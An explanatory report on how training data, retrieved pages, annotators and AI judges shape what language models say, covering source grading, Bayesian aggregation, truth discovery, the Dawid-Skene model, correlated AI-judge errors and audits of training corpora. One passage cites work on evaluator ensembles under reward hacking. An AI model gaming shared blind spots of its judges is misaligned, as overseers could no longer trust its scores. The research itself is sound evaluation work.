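# Judging AI outputs and data by the trustworthiness and bias of their sources

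## How sources and annotators shape what an AI system says

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. A model learns most of what it can state from web pages, books and computer code, not from facts its developers write in by hand. People and other AI models then judge its answers, and developers adjust it to fit those judgments. Many systems also look up web pages when a user asks something.

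A source is whoever or whatever a piece of data comes from, such as a website, a news outlet, a person or another AI model. Sources make mistakes, take sides and represent some groups more than others, and some of these errors and biases show up in an AI system's answers.

### Four points where a source enters an answer

Most developers keep their training data private, which makes it hard to trace any single answer to its sources. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because the institute publishes the data. In one demonstration, OLMo stated that the Space Needle, Seattle's observation tower, "was built for the 1962 World Fair". Sources can enter such an answer through the pretraining corpus, the preference data, the documents a system retrieves, and the labels testers use to judge its quality.

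In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a model works through a very large collection of text, the corpus, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. If the corpus repeats a date often enough, the model will probably produce that date, correct or not. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the training data of the OLMo language models for the wording of an answer. For one of the models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common wording, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the answer. For a sentence about the Space Needle, it found ten documents.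 For most documents from the pretraining data, a user can also open the address of the original web page. The address is part of the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and what anyone did to it afterwards.

Often a passage can't be traced to a single page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) examines a short biography of the singer Celine Dion in which the matches are fragments. One stops just before her birthplace, another starts with it, and another ends in the middle of a song title. Since the tool keeps only the longest matches, the fragments suggest that the model combined wording from many pages.

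A match between a model's output and its training data also doesn't show that the data caused the output. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as the harder task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In its test, researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, note which facts the model gets right only afterwards, and check whether a tracing method can pick out the abstracts that express those facts. Liu and colleagues write that the classic methods for estimating such influence take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens, and they caution against reading their own matches as causes or as supporting evidence. The matches in the Space Needle example therefore show where the words occur in the data, but not why the model produced them.

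A freshly pretrained model continues text but is poor at answering questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later generation of Olmo models, lists the next stages of training: supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which uses human or machine judgments of which answers are better; and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and shifts towards whatever scores well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.1 million example answers followed by about 150,000 pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. About 30,000 of the pairs come from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and fewer than 500 come from OpenAssistant, a collection that volunteers wrote.

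This method trains the model directly on the pairs. Other developers first train a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to score answers, and then use its scores to train the main model further. Either way, the annotator (the person or model that labels or rates the data) becomes a source. Suppose annotators who don't know when the tower was built tend to prefer the more confident of two answers. The model then learns to sound confident without learning the correct date.

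Retrieval means fetching documents, often from the web, for a model to read before it answers. A system that looks up the Space Needle will probably repeat the year on the page it finds, so its answer depends on which pages the search can reach. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested this on an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the vetted articles far less often, and only for being out of date, but the system left more questions unanswered when it relied on them. Retrieval works worst in a data void,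 a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

Judgments about whether an answer is good are also data, and they have their own source. Liu and colleagues had one human expert grade the relevance of the top five documents their tool listed for each of 98 conversations, on a scale from 0 to 3. They then switched to an AI judge, a language model that grades sources or answers, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its grades followed the expert's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same ordering throughout), but were a little lower, averaging 1.73 for the first document against the expert's 1.90. The team then used the AI judge's grades to adjust the tool's settings, so GPT-4o's standard of relevance now has some influence on what users see.

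### Bias, noise, falsehood and disagreement

Those grades differ in two ways. Bias is error or slant that consistently goes one way, while noise scatters in all directions and averages out. GPT-4o's shortfall of 0.17 looks like bias, though it is unclear from the numbers whether the model was strict or the expert generous. The rest of the disagreement may be mostly noise.

The difference matters when several annotators label the same item and their judgments must be combined into one label. The rule for combining them, such as a majority vote, is called the aggregation. Suppose a hundred people guess the year the tower opened, and each misses by about ten years in a random direction. Their average will typically miss by about one year, because the error of an average of independent guesses shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. If all hundred took the year from the same faulty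 web page, their average would be exactly as wrong as the page, and adding a thousand more people who used that page would not reduce the error.

A biased source can still be accurate. Einarsson and colleagues distinguish edited mainstream journalism, which follows editorial standards and is supposed to cover the different sides of an issue, from blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, which more often exist to express a position. They consider these opinionated sources a legitimate part of public debate, but not equivalent to a vetted source for factual claims. However, a partisan site can report a vote count correctly, and an encyclopedia with no stake in the matter can misprint a year. A model given only true statements could still produce a slanted account if whoever selected them left out the inconvenient ones, and checking each sentence of that account for truth would not reveal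 the slant.

Some labels answer factual questions, such as whether the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and an annotator who answers no is wrong. Others record subjective judgments. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a joke about the tower is offensive, so a majority vote shows which view was more common among the annotators, and the result depends on who they were. Preference data mix the two kinds. Annotators may prefer one answer because its date is right or because its tone is warmer, and a record of only the winner does not show which.

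### Credibility without a track record

Source reliability is how often a source's claims are true. Source credibility is how believable someone judges the source to be, and the two can differ. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports experiments in which language models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals. It also takes from earlier research a distinction between presumed and reputed credibility. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as a ministry or an anonymous account. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about the source. A source can have either kind without anyone having checked how often it was right.

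A source's credibility can change readers' opinions even when the content stays the same. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course booklets of four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either could be attributed to a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students answered questionnaires five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings, half attributed to trusted sources and half to distrusted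 ones.

Immediately after reading, opinion moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away) when the article carried a trusted name, and in 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The gap was widest on submarines, at 36% against zero, while on cinemas the distrusted source had slightly more effect. The students learned the facts about equally well in both conditions, answering 3.36 and 3.26 of four quiz questions correctly. Four weeks later, the effect had fallen by 10.7 percentage points for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 for distrusted ones, which left the two almost equal. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with the source, so their reason for rejecting it had faded.

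The sample was small, and the students had no choice about what they read. Every article named a source, so the design cannot separate the effect of trusting a source from the effect of distrusting one. But different booklets could attribute opposite conclusions to the same source, so a student who simply followed Oppenheimer would have adopted whichever view the booklet attributed to him.

### Grading the source apart from the claim

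Intelligence services have a routine meant to keep trust in a source from standing in for a check of the claim. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and people now know it as the Admiralty code or the NATO system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations (JDP 2-00)* (2011) has been in its fourth edition since August 2023 and includes the scale. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its information:

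| Letter: how reliable the source is | Number: how credible the information is |
|---|---|
| A: reliable without reservation | 1: other sources confirm it |
| B: reliable as a rule | 2: likely to be true |
| C: reliable to a fair degree | 3: may be true |
| D: more often unreliable than not | 4: open to doubt |
| E: not to be relied on | 5: unlikely to be true |
| F: no basis for a judgment | 6: no basis for a judgment |

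In the code, "credibility" describes the information, whereas Hovland and Weiss studied the credibility of the source. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard. A source rated B has been right in the past but leaves some doubt in a particular case. A source rated F has never been used before. Information rated 5 directly contradicts earlier reports. The standard requires separate judgments for the letter and the number, so every combination is possible. An improbable report from a usually reliable source gets B5, and confirmed information from an unreliable source gets E1.

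The B5 case shows why a good source does not settle whether a claim is true. The letter summarises the source's past performance, and *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* gives two ways in which a previously reliable source can mislead, by sincere error or by falling under hostile control. A reliable source's claim can also be probably false when claims of that kind are rarely true. Suppose a source judges claims correctly 95 times in 100, and only one in a hundred of the claims is true. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and the source affirms 95 of them. The other 9,900 are false, and it wrongly affirms 495. The source's affirmation therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 16% (95 out of 590), which still leaves the claim probably false.

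The code also sets a strict standard for confirmation. To award a 1, the grader must be certain that the new report comes from a different source than the information already on file; otherwise the best possible grade is 2. This guards against circular reporting, in which repetitions of one original report are mistaken for independent confirmation. The rule would apply to the ten documents behind the Space Needle sentence, since web pages copy from one another and a word-for-word match is, if anything, a hint of copying. Most of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training data would presumably get an F, because nobody has tracked their record. A document with an F may still be useful, but the reader has to judge its claims on other grounds.

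In practice, people find it hard to treat the two grades separately. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that graders mostly award matching pairs (A1, B2, C3) and may base the number on the letter. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, gave 74 intelligence analysts and 175 laypeople reports that already carried both grades. When participants rated how trustworthy the information was, the source's grade influenced them more than the information's grade. However, their stated likelihood of using a report was related to how accurate they thought it was.

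### What each kind of study can answer

Researchers have studied sources and annotators in AI systems with several methods, each suited to a different question. Formal theory shows how much one can infer about reliability from patterns of agreement alone, but its results depend on its assumptions, especially that errors are independent. Inspecting a dataset shows what a model was trained on, but not what the model learned from it. Studies of raters show who the annotators are and where they differ from one another or from the public.

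Controlled experiments test whether a slanted source causes a slanted answer by changing one source or label and holding the rest fixed, often with small models or invented documents. Comparisons with trained experts show how closely an AI system's ratings of outlets and answers match theirs, but any mistakes in the experts' ratings carry over into the results. An audit tests a dataset or system against stated criteria. An audit of a deployed assistant measures the answers users receive, but only for the questions asked and the weeks covered. Tests of remedies measure whether a change in the data, labels or retrieval reduces the error, and how much it reduces coverage or accuracy elsewhere.

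## Inferring which sources and annotators are reliable: the formal models

For most web pages and most labelled data, nobody has an answer key to check a source's errors against, so its reliability has to be inferred from which sources agree with each other and how often.

### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.3 before anyone reports on it (the prior), and a source asserts such claims with probability 0.9 when they are true and 0.1 when they are false. Once the source asserts the claim, its probability (the posterior) is

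0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The calculation is simpler in odds. The prior odds are 3 to 7, and the report multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.79 again. The report's effect on the odds depends only on this ratio. A website that repeats 90% of everything it hears, true or false, has a ratio of 1, so its reports leave the odds unchanged.

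If a second source with the same record also asserts the claim, and its errors are independent of the first source's, the odds grow ninefold again, to 243 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.97. But if the second source copied the first, it would have asserted the claim whether or not it was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.79. If the second source copies half the time and checks for itself otherwise, the probability is about 0.87.

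A single source would have to be right almost 99% of the time, instead of 90%, to bring the probability to 0.97. Adding a second, independent but mediocre source therefore raises the probability about as much as removing nearly nine tenths of the first source's errors.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann develop this approach in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), where belief in a report depends on how independent and reliable the sources are and how plausible and coherent the information is. One chapter, *Testimony* (2003), discusses how several independent witnesses can make an unlikely report more credible than a likely one. Suppose each witness has an even chance of knowing the answer and otherwise picks one at random. With two possible answers, a lone witness is right with probability 0.75, and two who agree are right with probability 0.90. With a hundred possible answers, a lone witness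 is right only about half the time, but two who agree are right with probability 0.99, because two guessers would rarely pick the same answer.

But agreement between sources can't make a claim more probable if none of them has any credibility on its own. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, summarises proofs by several philosophers, including Bovens and Hartmann, that under certain conditions coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim. For example, if independent sources each assert a claim as readily when it is false as when it is true, each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The product of those ratios is also 1, so the sources' agreement leaves the claim's probability unchanged.

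### Large crowds and common causes

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of eleven is right 92% of the time.

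The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who don't influence each other may still not be independent. The hundred guessers who all used one faulty web page were not independent, even if they never met. Voters may well err independently once the shared evidence is taken as given, but this doesn't rescue the theorem. When the evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger crowd is then more reliably wrong. A later version of the theorem allows for this. If the shared evidence points the right way on 90% of questions and misleads on the other 10%, even an unlimited crowd is right only 90% of the time.

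### Truth discovery

Both results take the reliability of the voters as known. Truth discovery is a family of methods for estimating it along with the answers. The general procedure, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe it, is a loop:

1. Give every source a starting level of trust, usually the same for all.
2. Score each claim by the trust in the sources that make it, and provisionally accept the claim with the highest score.
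3. Rescore each source by how well its claims did.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) is an early example. It treats a site's trust as the probability that one of its claims is true. The confidence in a claim is 1 minus the probability that every site making it is wrong, and a site's new trust is the average confidence of its claims. Suppose one site with a trust of 0.95 gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii, and two sites with a trust of 0.70 give Kenya. Hawaii scores 0.95 and Kenya scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so Hawaii wins, although a majority vote would pick Kenya. TruthFinder also lets similar claims support each other, and it uses a damping factor to reduce the effect of agreement, because sites copy each other. The damping applies equally to all sites, so it does not identify which ones copy.

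Other methods differ in how they turn trust into votes. In Investment, each source divides its trust equally among its claims and earns trust back from those that attract the most support. The survey also covers methods that minimise the total disagreement between trusted sources and the accepted answers, and methods that fit an explicit probability model. In practice, all of them alternate between the same two steps.

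*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared these methods with choosing the most common value, using data from 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-information sites. The sites gave conflicting values for 70% of items, though the researchers had expected clean data in both fields. About half of the conflicts came from ambiguity (such as different definitions of the same quantity), a fifth from outdated values, and the rest from apparent mistakes. For over 10% of items, the most common value was wrong. Truth-discovery methods found the correct value for 96% of items on average, but no method was consistently the best, and wrong information about the sites' trustworthiness or copying could make the results worse than having none. The researchers took the correct values for stocks from a vote among five well-known financial sites, and for flights from the airlines'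 own pages, so an error common to those five sites would have counted as correct.

### Catching the copiers

Li, Dong and colleagues found that sites did share data, often of low quality. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava had proposed a way to detect such copying, which relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If two sites are each right 80% of the time on questions with ten equally likely wrong answers, and they work independently, they give the same correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. If one copies the other, the figures are 80% and 20%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely but a shared mistake 50 times as likely, so a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying. Once the method flags a pair, it can discount the second site's vote.

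This reasoning has two weak points. It requires some idea of which answers are mistakes, so copy detection has to run inside the truth-discovery loop and can fail when truth discovery does. It also assumes that independent sources tend to make different mistakes, so a misconception that many people reach separately looks like copying.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, the largest published application of these ideas to the web, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google set out to rate sites by the correctness of their facts. Search engines relied more on signals such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it and mostly measures popularity.

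Sixteen programs extracted simple facts from web pages in the form of triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The model assumes that a source with accuracy A states the true value with probability A and each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Every source's accuracy starts at 0.8. The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each value from these accuracies, then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states, and repeats both steps.

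Extraction programs make far more mistakes than web pages do. In the paper's small example, four of eight pages give a nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya and two don't mention it, yet the five programs that read them return "USA" and "Kenya" twelve times each. The model therefore estimates separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true, so that a site does not lose trust because a program misread its pages.

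The team applied the method to 2.8 billion triples and scored 119 million pages on 5.6 million sites. They checked by hand 100 randomly chosen sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score over 0.5, so the method found accurate sites that few others linked to. Of 15 popular celebrity-gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

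Most of the sites that failed the hand check had too few substantive facts. A site about Hindi films can score well by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. The method also ignores anything that doesn't fit into a triple, so a site could earn a high score with correct birth dates and still give a slanted account of an election. It did not detect copying either. Dong and colleagues note that some sites copy their data from others and that nobody had yet scaled copy detection to billions of sources.

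### The Dawid-Skene model for annotators

Annotators pose the same problem, and statisticians had a solution well before the web. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and the true answer is unavailable. Its model is now a standard way to combine labels.

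It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true category, the probability that the annotator chooses each label. This captures more than overall accuracy, because an annotator may recognise nearly all toxic comments but also flag many harmless ones. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), π(k) is the share of items in category k, and θ(j, k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item in category k. The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps.

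The first step estimates the truth from the annotators. For each item, it multiplies the share of each category by the probability of every label the item received:

P(item is k) ∝ π(k) × θ(1, k, label from 1) × θ(2, k, label from 2) × …

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The second step estimates the annotators from the truth. Each item counts towards category k in proportion to P(item is k):

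θ(j, k, l) = (sum of P(item is k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of P(item is k) over all items that j labelled)

π(k) = average of P(item is k) over all items

This alternation is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". It never makes the fit to the data worse, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to guarantee in general.

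Suppose the method has found that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time, and the two now disagree with the one on a yes-or-no question. With an even prior and independent errors, the odds in favour of the first annotator are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 3.5

which is a probability of 0.78. The single annotator would also outweigh three such opponents, but not four.

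The type of error can matter just as much. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 0.11. This is because category 1 is rare (20% of items), the two who chose it mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, and the third annotator seldom misses a real category 1. An annotator who gives the same mix of labels regardless of the truth has no effect on the result, and one who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the model's estimates distinguish the two.

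### How agreement reveals accuracy, and when it misleads

For yes-or-no questions, we can calculate annotators' accuracy without an answer key by measuring how often they agree with each other. We define an annotator's edge as twice their accuracy minus 1, so a coin-tosser has an edge of 0 and a perfect annotator has an edge of 1. If errors are independent, two annotators with edges a and b agree with probability (1 + ab)/2, so their agreement rate gives the product ab. Adding a third annotator with edge c gives the products ac and bc, and then a² = (ab × ac)/bc.

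The three annotators from before have edges of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The first agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, and those two agree with each other on 58%. From these rates, the products of each pair's edges are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. The first annotator's edge a therefore satisfies a² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81, so a = 0.9, which is an accuracy of 95%. The agreement rates alone were enough to identify the best annotator.

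The agreement rates don't determine a unique set of accuracies, because −0.9 is also a square root of 0.81. Annotators who were right 5%, 30% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates. The method therefore has to assume that most annotators do better than chance, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial annotators the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

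If the two weaker annotators instead copy their answers from the same web page, which is right 70% of the time, each still agrees with the careful annotator on 68% of items, but they agree with each other on all of them. The same formula now estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the careful annotator's at 68%. No one could detect the error from the labels alone, because a model with two perfect annotators and one poor one fits them exactly. Running the procedure for longer won't change the result.

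Truth discovery fails in the same way. Suppose three sites copy a page that is wrong about four of ten facts, and two careful sites get all ten right. After the first round, the copying sites each score ten out of ten and the careful sites each score six, and every later round starts from those scores.

AI judges come close to this situation, because they learn from overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but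 no rule based on the votes alone could pick it out.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges contains. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. On the main dataset r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on this dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

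Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. This rate is the product of their individual error rates plus a term for correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap completely. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

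Some newer methods don't assume that judges are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependencies between judges directly, and *JABER* (2026) allows that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias. These methods can avoid treating correlated judgments as independent evidence, but they can't recover an error that every judge makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that if all judges overrate the same answer by the same amount, their disagreement stays the same, so neither their scores nor their disagreement can reveal the error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

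### What breaks the deadlock

The most direct outside reference is a set of items with known answers. In the case of the two copiers, one wrong answer on a known item is enough to disprove the model's estimate that they are 100% accurate. They are right 70% of the time, so there is a 97% chance that they would get at least one of ten known items wrong.

Known answers can also improve the procedure's starting estimates. Dong and colleagues cut their main error measure by about half, from 0.105 to 0.054, by setting the initial trust in sources using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of starting every source at 0.8. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key for that test, so the gain is probably smaller for facts not in Freebase. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started a Dawid-Skene model of two AI annotators from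 400 human labels. The human labels are essential there because two annotators give only one agreement rate, which cannot determine two accuracies.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when few known answers are available, it is usually better to keep the whole panel of judges and use the answers to correct each judge's scores than to use them to pick the best judges and drop the rest. Either way, the items with known answers have to resemble the other items, because an annotator who does well on capital cities may still share a common misconception about vaccines.

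Provenance also helps by showing which reports share a source. If a record shows that the two weaker annotators used the same page, their two votes count as one, and the probability that the careful annotator is right rises from 0.78 to 0.89. The Admiralty code's rule that confirmation must come from a different source is a manual version of this check. However, provenance does not show whether the page was correct, and two pages with no recorded connection may still depend on an unrecorded third page.

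Expert checks are slow, so they are best used on items where they could change the result, such as those on which annotators disagree. Some checks should also go to randomly chosen items on which all annotators agree, because they may all have made the same error.

Logic can replace some of this checking. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and researchers can detect it without knowing which claim is true. For the models' written answers, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The test can't distinguish these from correct answers.

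### Labels with no single truth to recover

All of these methods assume that there is a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial premise of jury theorems and notes that there may be no fact that makes a judgment of taste correct. The same goes for subjective labels, such as whether a joke is offensive.

The Dawid-Skene model can be fitted to such labels, but the results can be misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators find a certain type of joke harmless and 30 consistently find it insulting. The model can fit this pattern by treating "harmless" as the truth and the 30 as people who mislabel harmless jokes. It then gives their labels less weight and reports near certainty about a question on which almost a third of the annotators disagree with the majority. The model becomes more confident that the minority view is an error as the minority becomes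 more consistent.

One reply is that the question was badly posed. "Is this joke offensive?" may have no single answer, but "What share of adults in this country would find it offensive?" has one that an ordinary survey can estimate. The 30 annotators' labels are then part of the answer rather than failures to detect something, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the 100 people resemble the population in question.

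Even tasks that look factual can involve differences of opinion. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, but acknowledges that it may reflect the most common preference rather than a fact on items where people were divided. Some of the errors that the nine judges shared may therefore be reasonable minority readings. A statistical model can't distinguish errors from such readings using the labels alone, so someone has to decide, before combining the labels, whether to correct a disagreement as a mistake or record it as an opinion.

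## What training data contains and what developers disclose about it

When a training corpus is public, researchers can check which sources it contains instead of inferring their quality from patterns of agreement. Most of these checks examine Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a foundation has collected since 2008, or corpora that developers have filtered from it. Developers train the most widely used language models partly on this text.

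A thorough audit has six steps:

1. Draw a sample, since nobody can read billions of pages.
2. Identify each page's domain (the website it comes from), language and date.
3. Match the domains to existing ratings of outlets, for example for accuracy or state control.
4. Look for duplicates.
5. Compare the corpus before and after filtering, to see what the filters removed.
6. Have people check some of the labels by hand, including labels that a program assigned.

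Few audits do all six, and sampling alone takes some care. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used reservoir sampling, which reads a corpus once and keeps a fixed number of documents, N. The first N documents fill the sample. After that, document number i enters with probability N/i and replaces a randomly chosen one, so every document in the corpus has the same chance of being in the final sample.

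A sample that gives every page an equal chance of selection can include too few pages of a rare kind. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the web's most linked-to sites with its periphery. The top tier has only about 900 domains, so they included all of them, sampled the five lower tiers, and weighted the results to match the real mix of pages.

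### Domains, dates and countries

One of the first audits of a web-scale corpus examined C4, a dataset of 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens that Google researchers had filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that Google's patent search site contributed more text to C4 than any other website, ahead of Wikipedia and every newspaper. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many were probably machine-translated. Some older patents had also been through scanning software, which misspells and drops words.

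The team estimated the age of C4's pages from the date the Internet Archive first saved them. By that measure, 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and a long tail was 10 to 20 years old. But the Archive had saved only about 65% of the pages, sometimes months after they appeared.

The team also located the servers of 175,000 pages and found 51.3% of them in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US. Many sites rent space in foreign data centres, so server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, and the real gap may be smaller.

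The mix of websites affects the slant of the text. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention particular ethnicities. They found that 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles.

### Matching sites to ratings

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media in FineWeb, a public corpus with over 15 trillion tokens of English, and in its multilingual companion. They used State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model proposed web addresses for each outlet, people checked them, and a program then extracted every page from those addresses, producing 118 million articles.

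State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the proportion of state media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024, publishers began to opt out of web crawling, and pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. So a corpus can shift towards less independent sources because other publishers withdraw, even if its developers change nothing.

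The size of the shift depends on which year's ratings are used. The team applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. The ratings measure control, not accuracy.

State media supply a much larger share of the text in languages with few web pages. In the multilingual corpus, they account for 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The share is 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, all of it from independent broadcasters. A model that learns one of these languages from the web gets a sizable share of its text from a few outlets.

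Many of the 118 million articles are copies, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing the copies between crawls as well would leave 58 million articles. Li, Haider and colleagues kept the copies because a model trained on the corpus would be trained on them too.

### Political leaning, document by document

Most web pages don't come from an outlet that anyone has rated, so Ceron and colleagues classified individual documents. They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 from each of six public training sets. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two decided when they disagreed.

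| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers for Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
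| Dolci DPO | Preference pairs for Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents are rarer in the data for the later training stages, but those that occur lean further left.

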